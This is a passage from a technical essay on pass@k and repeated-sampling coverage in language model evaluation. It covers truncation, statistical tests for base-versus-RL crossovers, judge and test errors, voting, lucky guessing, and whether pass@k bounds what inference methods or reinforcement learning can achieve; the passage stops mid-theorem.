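Theory gives a limit for pass@k at very large budgets, though not a useful one. As *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) notes, softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, gives every word in the vocabulary a probability above zero, however small. The probability of a whole answer is a product of these probabilities, so it is also above zero. If any correct answer fits within the length limit, then p > 0 and pass@k tends to 1 as k grows.

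With unlimited samples, even a model that has learned nothing would solve every problem. If it picked evenly among 100,000 tokens at each step, it would write a given 50-token answer with probability 10^(−250), which is tiny but not zero. Success in the limit therefore doesn't measure ability. A good model differs from a useless one in how many samples it needs.

Users often sample from a truncated distribution, which leaves out unlikely tokens. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes the common versions. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95. Some answers then have a probability of exactly zero. If every correct answer to a problem contains a token that truncation removes at that point, p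 is also zero and no number of samples will solve the problem, which puts a ceiling on coverage.

Truncation can make sensible text impossible to sample. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports a test in which top-p sampling left "Trump" as the only possible word after "Donald", so no number of samples at that setting could have continued with "Duck".

The ceiling comes from the sampling setting, though, and turning truncation off removes it without changing the weights. It can even depend on whether a program applies truncation or temperature first. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, with top-p set to 0.95 and temperature to 0.5. If the program truncates first, both tokens survive, and the temperature then cuts the less likely one to about 1.2%. If it applies the temperature first, the likelier token already has 98.8%, and truncation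 deletes the other. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports that, of two popular programs for running models, llama.cpp truncates first by default and transformers applies the temperature first. The paper, which studies models that get stuck repeating themselves, proves that changing the temperature alone never makes escape impossible, but top-p sampling does so wherever the loop's next token has a probability at or above the threshold.

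Some research uses "support" for something narrower than the set of outputs with non-zero probability. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) use "empirical support" for the questions with a verified success at a stated number of samples. They find that after reinforcement learning, more questions lose a verified success than gain one. The trained model may still be able to solve the lost questions, only less often. If it fails a question in all 128 samples, its success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% by the rule of three.

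### When two curves cross

Much of the argument about reinforcement learning depends on comparing the coverage curves of a trained model and the base model it started from. The trained model usually does better with one sample, but the base model sometimes overtakes it at large k, which many researchers take as evidence that training added no new abilities. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so an unusual batch can shift a whole stretch of a curve up or down. Separate error bars at each k are therefore not enough to determine whether the two curves really cross.

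Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, proposes a test based on D(k), the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's on the same problems. To estimate how much D(k) could vary by chance, Yang multiplies each problem's deviation from the average by a random number, recomputes the curve, and repeats this 4,000 times. Each problem gets one random number for all values of k, which preserves the correlation between D(k) at different values of k. Yang then uses the simulated curves to build a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time, and counts a crossover as real only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

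Few crossings pass. Yang tested nine publicly available trained models with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met the standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Results were clearer with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, 1,060 new competition problems and 128 samples per problem from each model:

| Trained model | Lead over base model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Crossing supported? |
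|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

The token limit alone can change whether two models' pass@k curves cross. On one set of 1,000 problems, the curves for DeepScaleR and its base model did not cross at a limit of 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with statistical support at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, the base model ran out of tokens on 30.6% of its answers and DeepScaleR on 12.2%, and the grader marked unfinished answers as wrong.

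A crossing that fails the test may still be real. With 1,000 problems and 256 samples on each, Yang estimates that the test would have certified a crossing of the size seen for ProRL at a 16,000-token limit only 14% of the time. Adding problems helps much more than adding samples per problem. For DeepScaleR at the same limit, spreading about a million answers over 4,000 problems gives an 88% chance of detecting a loss, while spreading them over 1,000 problems gives only a 49% chance.

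Yang traces the two supported crossings to 33 of the 1,060 problems, which the base model solved at least once in 128 samples and the trained model never solved. Removing these problems eliminates the crossings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the base model cannot be ahead at k = 128 once every problem that only it solved is removed. The wrong answers are better evidence. On these problems, more than half of the trained models' answers repeated the same mistake, compared with about a third on other hard problems.

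The paper also has the most direct test of extrapolation. Yang trained five versions of a small mathematics model, four with reinforcement learning and one on written solutions, and drew 256 samples from each version on each of 3,000 new problems. Yang then fitted a flexible statistical model to the results, used it to predict results for larger budgets, and recorded the predictions before drawing 4,096 new samples on each of the 700 hardest problems.

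Close to 256 samples, the predictions held up well. The fit put the crossings for the four reinforcement-learning versions between k = 196 and k = 321, and they appeared between 178 and 234. At 4,096 samples, it had one of those versions 1.2 points ahead of the base model and the version trained on written solutions 0.3 points behind. In fact the former was 0.3 points behind and the latter 0.8 points ahead. The 90% intervals did contain every measured value, but at that budget they were about six points wide, roughly ten times the differences in question. (The measurements are not decisive either. At 4,096 samples, all four reinforcement-learning versions trailed the base model, but by margins that the 95% bands could not distinguish from zero.)

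Yang gives the same explanation as for the thousand failures. The model will usually fail all 256 attempts at a problem whether its success rate per attempt is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. With 4,096 attempts, it has a 98% chance of solving the easier problem at least once and a 4% chance of solving the harder one.

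## What counts as solved: guesses, faulty tests and choosing an answer

A problem counts towards coverage when a judge accepts at least one sample, but judges can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. In the GSM8K problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never "solved", the gambler's average loss over three horse races is 3.50 dollars, but the official answer is 3 dollars. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct got credit for the problem because it gave the official answer, as Brown and colleagues noticed when they read some of its solutions. Because of this error in the answer key, the weaker model had 100% coverage on the 128 problems and the stronger one had 99.2%.

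For a single problem, let g be the probability that a sample is right and the judge accepts it, e the probability that it is wrong but accepted, and m the probability that it is right but rejected. The measured pass@k is then 1 − (1 − g − e)^k, while the true pass@k is 1 − (1 − g − m)^k. The measured value is too high when e exceeds m and too low when m exceeds e.

Repeated sampling makes it more likely that the judge will accept at least one wrong answer. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but one sample in a thousand is a wrong answer that the judge accepts. The problem would count as solved 0.1% of the time with one sample and 63% of the time with 1,000.

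### Picking one answer from a fixed set

A user with no judge at hand has to pick one of the samples. Coverage is then an upper bound on how often the chosen answer is right, because no rule can pick a right answer from a set that has none. This holds for each set of samples separately, so it requires no assumptions about the model, and the samples need not be independent. The rule can be anything from a coin toss to a panel of experts, as long as it returns one of the samples and the same judge is used to score coverage and the chosen answers.

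Practical rules for choosing an answer can fall far short of the bound. Brown and colleagues tested three on their mathematics samples. Majority voting returns the most common final answer. The other two use a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers. One returns the top-scoring sample, and the other takes a vote weighted by the scores. As the number of samples on MATH increased from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the rule that gained the most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

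Majority voting stops improving with more samples because the winning answer stops changing. Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the model's most common answer, so its accuracy converges to the share of problems on which that answer is right. The proof just applies the law of large numbers to the vote counts. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a similar proof for the case where a right answer competes with a single wrong answer.

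On some problems, voting becomes less accurate as the number of samples grows. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and a scatter of other answers the rest of the time. With 100 samples, coverage is practically 100%, but the vote is right only about 11% of the time, and with 1,000 samples it is almost never right.

The vote settles fairly early unless the top two answers are close in probability. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva model, roughly estimates that if the probabilities of the top two answers differ by d, about 4/d² samples are enough to tell them apart. That is 100 samples for a difference of 0.2 and 400 for a difference of 0.1. *Best-of-∞* (2025) takes the result of a vote over infinitely many samples as its target and proposes a way to approximate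 it by adapting the number of samples to each problem.

Bay and Yearick measured the limit on a public set of answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, with 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88%, while the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. Voting still helped a lot, since a single sample was right only about 27% of the time. The model got more than half of its samples right on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where right answers weren't a majority but the wrong ones were too scattered to win.

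A reward model has no such fixed limit, because its ceiling depends on how well it ranks answers. A perfect one would reach full coverage. But more samples give wrong answers more chances to score highly, and accuracy with the reward model that Brown's team used stopped improving at around 100 samples, much as it did with the vote.

The gap is smaller for recent reasoning models. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open models 150 competition problems and drew 16 answers to each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was among the 16 samples 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the right answer 43% of the time, so no method of choosing among them could have fixed most of these failures.

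A method that writes new answers can exceed the bound. Ma and Zhang also had each model write eight programs to compute the answer, and they replaced the voted answer if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.59 wrong answers per 100 questions and made no right answers wrong. Requiring only five programs to agree corrected slightly more (2.81) but made 0.67 right answers per 100 questions wrong. Eight more ordinary answers from the same model rarely changed the result. The programs are extra attempts, so the comparison with 16 samples does not use equal numbers of attempts.

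Voting helps much less when the task takes many steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested agents, which are models that act through a series of steps, and found that voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. An early wrong action can commit a run to a wrong path, and the other runs often make the same mistake. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

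### Right answers by guessing

A judge that checks only the final answer counts a lucky guess as correct. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right with probability 1/4, so k samples include the right option with probability 1 − 0.75^k. That is 25% for one sample, 94.4% for ten and 99.7% for twenty.

With enough samples, coverage on four-option multiple-choice questions barely distinguishes knowledge from guessing. A model that knows half of the answers and guesses the rest scores 62.5% with one sample, 37.5 points more than a model that guesses every answer. With ten samples it scores 97.2%, and its lead shrinks to 2.8 points. Trying each option once would score 100% in four attempts without using a model.

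Open-ended questions offer less protection against guessing than they seem to. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) tests a baseline that ignores the question and submits the k most common answers in the benchmark's training set. On the same 128 MATH problems that Brown's team had used, the baseline solved 73% with 1,000 guesses, well above the 57% that Pythia-160M reached with 10,000 samples. It also beat all the other Pythia models.

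Results for stronger models are mixed. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 97% of the problems with 1,000 samples, while a mixture of ten samples from the model and 990 common answers solved 91%. Yona and colleagues conclude that models either know the answer or can do little better than informed guessing. This somewhat understates Llama's performance, since going from 91% to 97% cuts the share of unsolved problems by two-thirds. The comparison also favours the mixture because its 990 common answers are all different, while independent samples often repeat.

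The mixture did better still on EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions, where it outperformed both pure sampling and pure guessing at large k. A method that uses a frozen model can therefore beat pass@k with the same number of attempts, but only if the method class allows a program to look up common answers in a training set.

To see how the weak models reached right answers, Yona and colleagues read ten solutions from Pythia-12B that ended in one. Nine had invalid reasoning. One of those nine reached 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happened to be the correct answer.

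In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose counting a sample as a success only if both its final answer and its reasoning are correct. They call this metric CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the working that a model writes before its answer. It uses the usual pass@k estimator with a smaller count of successes. If four of ten samples have the right answer but only one of those four has sound reasoning, pass@3 is 1 − C(6, 3)/C(10, 3), or 0.83, while CoT-Pass@3 is 1 − C(9, 3)/C(10, 3), or 0.30.

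One study compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. When only the final answer had to be correct, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it as the number of samples grew. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

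The result matters to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, but it comes from one pair of models. The trained model had a less clear advantage on two easier mathematics sets and showed no gain on a set with many physics problems.

The check on reasoning can also make mistakes. Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read themselves, so they had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model grade each one several times, and they checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by luck in 1% of its samples, and the grader wrongly approves 5% of those. With 1,024 samples, the problem would still have a 40% chance of counting as solved. Accepting a solution only if it passes every grading reduces this risk, but the grader must also judge the reasoning complete, so it may reject solutions that are sound but terse.

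Brown and colleagues read 105 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose answers matched the GSM8K key, three for each of 35 problems, and found little guessing. The reasoning was valid in 96 samples and flawed in six, and the other three belonged to the problem with the faulty key. Excluding that problem, the reasoning was valid in 11 of the 12 samples from problems with a success rate below 10%.

This is compatible with the result for Pythia-12B. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is good at grade-school mathematics, so its valid solutions far outnumber its lucky guesses. Pythia-12B can rarely solve a MATH problem properly, so most of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

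The effect on coverage depends on v, the share of right answers that have valid reasoning. Requiring valid reasoning lowers the single-attempt success rate from p to vp, which for small p has about the same effect as multiplying the number of samples by v. If v is 94%, as Brown's team found, this makes little difference. If v is 10%, as the ten Pythia solutions suggest, the model needs about ten times as many samples to reach the same coverage.

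The share may well fall as problems get harder. The manual check cannot rule this out because it covered only five problems with a success rate below 10%, including the one with the faulty key. The last part of a coverage curve comes from problems that the model solves once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, and on these even a low rate of lucky guesses could account for most of the successes.

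### Tests that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

Software tests can be faulty in less obvious ways than answer keys. Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, or 11.3%, had flaky tests, which may pass code on one run and fail it on the next. For 30 of them, even the reference solution sometimes failed. In other cases, the inconsistency came partly from the model's code. Two issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, and some of the model's solutions passed only when the items came out in the order the tests required.

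Brown's team ran the flaky tests 11 times on each solution and took the majority result. This offers less protection when there are many samples. A solution that passes 30% of single runs still passes a majority of 11 independent runs about 8% of the time, and among twenty such solutions there is an 80% chance that at least one gets through. Flakiness probably did not matter much here, because the team found a similar coverage curve after removing all 34 issues with flaky tests.

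The tests in CodeContests, by contrast, sometimes reject correct solutions. The dataset includes Python solutions listed as correct for 122 of its problems, and on 35 of these the tests reject at least one listed solution. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that the problem description rules out, such as zero where the number must be positive. A model can still happen to produce the expected output, so these errors usually lower its success rate without making it zero.

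False rejections are the less serious error for a user who can keep sampling, because another right answer may pass. More samples do not help with false acceptances. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, consider a program that draws samples until one passes the tests and then returns it. In the notation above, the returned answer is right with probability

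g/(g + e),

which does not depend on the number of samples. If right and wrong programs each pass the tests in 1% of samples, half of the returned programs are wrong however long the user is willing to wait.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval and MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. Both have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, accepted the programs that passed the original tests, and treated a program as correct if it also passed the extended ones. Accepted programs from weaker models were more likely to fail the extended tests than those from stronger models. One such program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to integers. The original tests didn't catch this error because they contained only integers for that task.

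For several weak models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single sample from GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, so resampling until a program passed those tests could never match GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy.

The best number of samples can be very small if wrong answers are heavily penalized. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for returning a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one, and subtracted nothing for sampling. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they tested. At that penalty, returning a program raises the expected score only if the program is right more than 80% of the time. Easy tasks produce a program that passes the tests within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remain, a passing program is more likely to be wrong. With a high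 enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. With smaller penalties, the best limit was much higher for some models, so a limit of five does not apply in general.

Stroebl and colleagues describe their limit as an upper bound on resampling at any compute budget. It holds for that method with those tests, but it is not a bound on what the model can do. In the example with 1% right and 1% wrong programs, a thousand samples almost certainly include a right one. A user who wrote better tests, or compared how the passing programs behave on new inputs, could pick a right one more than half the time.

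### When coverage is not even a lower bound

The best method in a class does at least as well as pass@k only if the same judge scores both. If a published coverage figure uses a different judge from the one that matters in practice, it can be higher than anything a user could achieve.

Formal proofs are the safest case. A proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so e is zero and measured coverage is a sound lower bound, provided the formal statement means the same as the original problem. A judge that sometimes rejects right answers but never accepts wrong ones is also safe, because its errors can only make the model look weaker than it is.

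Coverage can be too high if the tests accept wrong programs more often than they reject right ones. It can also be too high if the evaluator cares about the reasoning but checks only final answers, especially when there are few plausible answers and many samples. Whether a lucky guess should count depends on the use. For example, a guessed password still opens an account, but a guessed answer to a mathematics problem is no evidence that the model could write the proof.

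Coverage is least useful as a lower bound for someone who has no way to check answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH was measured by checking its samples against the official answers. A user without those answers would have scored about 41% with the selection rules that Brown's team tried, and the high coverage does not guarantee that a better rule exists.

An evaluator can correct for wrongly accepted answers without reading every sample, because coverage needs only one right answer per problem. They can read each problem's accepted samples until they find a correct one, and count only the problems where they do. If they judge the samples reliably, this gives a lower bound on true coverage. For 128 problems with 10,000 samples each, this might take a few hundred readings instead of more than a million, although problems where nearly every accepted answer is wrong would take longer.

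## The argument that pass@k is an upper bound, premise by premise

The idea that pass@k is an upper bound comes mostly from research on training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, using the base model's coverage as the standard of comparison.

This training uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and the training makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

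### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues tested publicly released models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on six mathematics benchmarks and on sets of programming and visual problems. For mathematics, they drew between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem from each base model and its trained version, at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p sampling at 0.95. The trained versions did better with one sample, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples and then moved ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

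The base and trained models solved mostly the same problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, one of which the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning capacity "remains bounded by that of its base model". They treat the base model's pass@256 as a ceiling and measure how far the trained model's single-sample accuracy falls below it. On 821 competition problems held out from training, the gap exceeded 40 points for all six training algorithms they compared.

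Some of their own figures don't fit this conclusion very well. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B and versions of it trained with three of the algorithms.

| Version | Held-out problems, k = 1 | k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
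| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

At k = 256, all six algorithms produced a model that scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500, and three did so on the held-out problems. These leads are too small to mean much, since one point on MATH500 is five problems, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k. In this experiment, the base model beat only the versions with the most training by a wide margin, so at least part of the loss at large k depends on the amount of training.

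The same team also looked at whether the base model could have generated the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they computed the base model's perplexity on 16 solutions from the trained model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so a low value means that the base model assigns the text high probability. The values were low, which the team took as evidence that the base model already contains these lines of reasoning.

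A solution with low perplexity can still have a tiny probability as a whole. At a perplexity of 1.2, a solution of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10^(−79). The base model's success rate p, which perplexity does not measure, is the sum of the probabilities of all correct solutions. The model can write a correct solution in a vast number of ways, so p is much larger than the probability of any one of them.

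Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) turned the idea of a boundary into a benchmark, *MATH-Beyond*. They began with 53,682 mathematics problems and removed those whose answers a program might misread. From the problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed 16 times, they took a random subset and kept those whose official answer at least one of two stronger models could reproduce. They then drew 1,024 samples per problem from each of about 20 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. At least one model failed on 181 problems, and all 11 base models failed on 41. The problems are ordinary high-school competition mathematics, with a median difficulty for humans of 4 out of 10 as rated by GPT-5.

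The benchmark tests whether a model can learn through training to solve problems that its base model fails. One base model failed on 115 of the problems, and three versions of it trained by reinforcement learning solved 6, 9 and 11 of them, again with 1,024 samples each. A larger base model failed on 99, and its trained version, Skywork-OR1-7B, solved 21 of them. Models trained by distillation, which uses solutions written by a stronger model, solved far more. Qwen3-4B solved 66 of the 112 problems that its base model had failed, and Qwen3-8B solved 77 of 116.

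The smaller of these gains may be partly due to chance. A base model with a 1 in 1,000 success rate on a problem has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts. If it does, it still has a 64% chance of solving the problem in a second run of the same size. A fair measure of what training added would exclude the problems that the base model solves in a second run.

More recent papers explicitly treat pass@k as an upper bound. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "the upper bound of the solution space accessible to RL optimization". *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the base model's coverage a "latent upper bound" that the accuracy of trained models has yet to approach. The question is still disputed, as shown by *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose full title ends "Beyond the Base Model".

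### A trained descendant is a different model

All of these papers compare a base model with a descendant whose weights have changed. A bound on descendants would mean that no amount of reinforcement learning lifts a model above its base's pass@k. This is independent of a bound on the frozen model, which would mean that no method of using the original weights does better than repeated sampling.

Distillation takes a model well past its base's pass@1,024, but it adds new information to the weights from the teacher's solutions, so the result is no evidence about what the old weights could do. Reinforcement learning has an obstacle that a frozen model does not face, because it can only reinforce right answers that turn up during training. Yue's team drew eight samples per problem in most of their own training runs. If each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, eight samples will include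 a right answer less than 1% of the time. A training run that never solves such a problem is therefore weak evidence about what a search program could do by using the frozen model more cleverly.

The bound is doubtful even for descendants, at least on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps with independent outcomes, the base model gets each one right 40% of the time, and training on single steps raises that to 95%. The base model completes the whole task about once in 9,500 attempts, so its pass@1,024 is about 10%. The trained model completes it 60% of the time in one attempt. The base model could already do every step, yet the trained model's single-attempt accuracy is six times the supposed ceiling. The k at which the two models' pass@k curves cross therefore depends a lot on the experimenter's choice of task length.

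### Four premises for a frozen model

The argument for a frozen model takes four premises.

1. Any right answer that a method can extract from the model has a non-zero probability under the model.
2. Repeated sampling with k samples solves the problems whose success rate p is well above 1/k.
3. No other method with the same budget solves problems whose p is well below 1/k.
4. p belongs to the model and doesn't depend on the prompt or the sampling settings.

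If all four premises hold, every method solves roughly the same problems at a given budget, and pass@k is close to a ceiling. The ceiling is only approximate because the premises don't determine what happens when p is near 1/k. Repeated sampling solves such a problem about 63% of the time, and another method might do somewhat better.

Premise 2 is correct. By the formula for pass@k, the chance of solving a problem is over 99% when p is 5/k, about 10% when p is 0.1/k, and about 1% when p is 0.01/k. But the premise describes only what repeated sampling achieves, so it supports a lower bound, and an upper bound also requires the other premises.

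Premise 1 is usually true, but it adds very little to the argument because softmax makes it hold even for a model that has learned nothing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would produce a correct solution, and they reply that their base models succeed at realistic values of k, such as 128 or 1,024. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how large p is rather than on whether p is zero.

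Strictly speaking, premise 1 is false in their experiments, because top-p sampling at 0.95 rules out some answers that the same weights could otherwise produce.

Tool use is another case where the right answer's non-zero probability puts no useful limit on the method that finds it. A model that had to guess the digits of the product of two 25-digit numbers would need something like 10^50 attempts, but it needs only one if it writes a line of code and an interpreter runs it.

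### The same weights have many values of p

Premise 4 fails in practice, including in the experiments behind the ceiling claim. Researchers usually show a base model a few worked examples in the prompt, because it has had no training in answering questions. Yue and colleagues left the examples out so that the base model and its trained version would get the same prompt, and they report that the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses as a result. This is a defensible choice for comparing two models, but someone trying to get the most from the frozen base model would have no reason to leave the examples out. If the bare prompt spoiled nine in ten answers that would otherwise be right, p would be a tenth of what a better prompt could give, and the base model would need about ten times as many samples to reach the same pass@k.

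Temperature also changes p, as the Codex experiments showed, and so can the order in which a model fills in its answer. Ni and colleagues tested the effect of order with diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. The standard mode fills in the blanks where the model's confidence is highest, but the same weights can also be used to work strictly from left to right. The researchers drew 1,024 samples per problem in each mode from LLaDA-Instruct. On HumanEval, 21.3% of the problems (about 35) were solved only in the left-to-right samples, and 0.6% (about one) only in the standard samples.

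An evaluator who took the standard mode's pass@1,024 as this model's ceiling would have been wrong about some 35 problems, and the better mode used no more samples. Ni and colleagues trace the difference to words such as "Therefore" and "Since", where an argument can branch in several directions. In the standard mode, the software tends to leave these words until the surrounding text has determined where the argument goes, so the samples include fewer alternatives. Coverage at 8, 32 and 128 samples fell with each increase in the software's freedom to choose its next blank.

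If we try to repair the argument by defining p as the highest success rate under any prompt and any settings, p is close to 1 for nearly every problem, because one of the possible prompts contains the answer.

### Methods that bring their own answers

Suppose the answer to a problem is 73, and the model outputs it once in a million attempts. Adding "The answer is 73. Write it down." to the prompt raises its success rate to nearly 1. This prompt counts as an inference method, so it is a counterexample to a bound over all methods, as is a program that prints 73 without calling the model.

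One response is to require a single prompt for all problems, written before anyone knows what the problems are. This rule is sensible on a finite benchmark, but in principle the choice of prompt could still greatly affect which problems the model solves, because a prompt can contain a procedure for working out answers.

*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that there is a single transformer (the type of network behind most language models), of fixed and finite size, that can be prompted to compute any function a computer can compute. For each function, the same prompt works for every input. The prompt cannot simply list the answers, because it is finite and there may be infinitely many inputs.

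Their proof builds the transformer by hand. The prompt encodes a program for a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on two tapes. The transformer runs the program by writing each step in its chain of thought, and it works out the current state of the tapes by looking back over the steps so far. This is reasonably efficient, since a computation that takes t steps on a standard theoretical computer needs at most on the order of t·log t steps of written reasoning.

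Premise 4 is completely wrong for this transformer, which can add numbers or factor them depending on the prompt. Because it always picks its top-scoring token, changing the prompt can move p from 0 to 1. Its weights contain the ability to follow a program but no knowledge of arithmetic, which the prompt writer has to supply.

The theorem is about a transformer that Qiu and colleagues constructed, and it does not directly apply to trained models. It assumes exact arithmetic, chains of thought of any finite length, and an attention mechanism that, unlike the usual one, attends only to the highest-scoring positions. A trained model makes mistakes when simulating a program. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would finish a 10,000-step program without error about once in 22,000 attempts. The theorem therefore shows that no general fact about transformers could justify a ceiling over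 all prompts, but it does not establish how much a good prompt adds for any model in use today.

### Method classes

The table sorts inference methods into classes by what they may query.

| Method class | What a method may query | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling | Finished answers drawn with one prompt and one setting, and a verifier for those answers | Repeated sampling |
| Changing prompts | Finished answers drawn with prompts that the method rewrites as it goes | Revising an earlier attempt |
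| Access to probabilities | The model's next-token probabilities | Searching for the most probable answers |
| Partial checks | A process verifier, which judges whether a partial answer can still be completed correctly | Tree search |
| Outside tools | Programs, search engines and other systems | Running code that the model wrote |

In every class, the designer must fix the method before seeing the problems, so that it can't contain their answers. The method may still include general know-how, such as algorithms, advice on proof techniques and lists of common answers. It may also combine several kinds of query.

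In the fixed-sampling class, pass@k is an upper bound on a method's probability of success. The draws are independent and come from the same distribution, so each is right with probability p regardless of the earlier ones. The method may inspect the answers, sort them, or stop early, but it can submit only answers it has drawn, so it fails whenever all of its draws are wrong. With at most k draws, that happens with probability at least (1 − p)^k. The method therefore succeeds with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k.

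The same formula gives the number of draws needed. On average, it takes 1/p draws to get the first right answer. If p is 1 in 10,000, a method in this class needs about 6,900 draws for an even chance of success and about 30,000 for a 95% chance, whatever it does between draws.

The proof requires a separate budget for each problem. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.5, the other half have p = 0.01, and the method may use ten samples per problem on average. Drawing ten for each solves 9.6% of the hard problems. A method that stops as soon as it has a right answer uses about two samples on each easy problem, so it can draw up to 18 for each hard one and solve 16.5% of them. This method is still in the fixed-sampling class.

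### Foster and colleagues' theorem

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove a theorem in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that extends the requirement of about 1/p samples to a larger class of algorithms, including ones that learn from feedback. They study alignment algorithms, which take a base model and a source of rewards and return a policy that assigns new probabilities to responses. The aim is a high average reward without straying too far from the base model. A constant β sets the weight of the penalty for straying, so a small β lets the policy stray a long way.

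Write π(y | x) for the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, and π*(y | x) for the probability under the best possible policy. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

C = max π*(y | x) / π(y | x), taken over all prompts and responses.

This differs from coverage, the share of problems solved. If the best policy nearly always gives one particular correct answer, and the base model gives it with probability p, then C is about 1/p. Foster and colleagues informally describe C as the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a high reward by chance.

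The algorithm can interact with the model only through a sampling oracle. It submits a prompt and gets back one response together with d numbers that describe it, the response's features. In the stronger version of the oracle, the algorithm also submits a list of weights θ and gets a sample from a reweighted model, in which the probability of each response is proportional to

π(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β).

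Here φ(x, y) is the list of features, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The algorithm isn't given the base probabilities or the features in advance. A separate reward oracle scores any response the algorithm submits.

Theorem 2.1 covers any algorithm that works on every problem with at most Y possible responses and a coverage coefficient of at most C*. In the proof, "works" means that at least three times in four the algorithm gets within 0.25 of the best achievable score, where rewards run from 0 to 1. Both θ and the feature lists have length at most 1. Such an algorithm must either ask for at least Y/8 rewards or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

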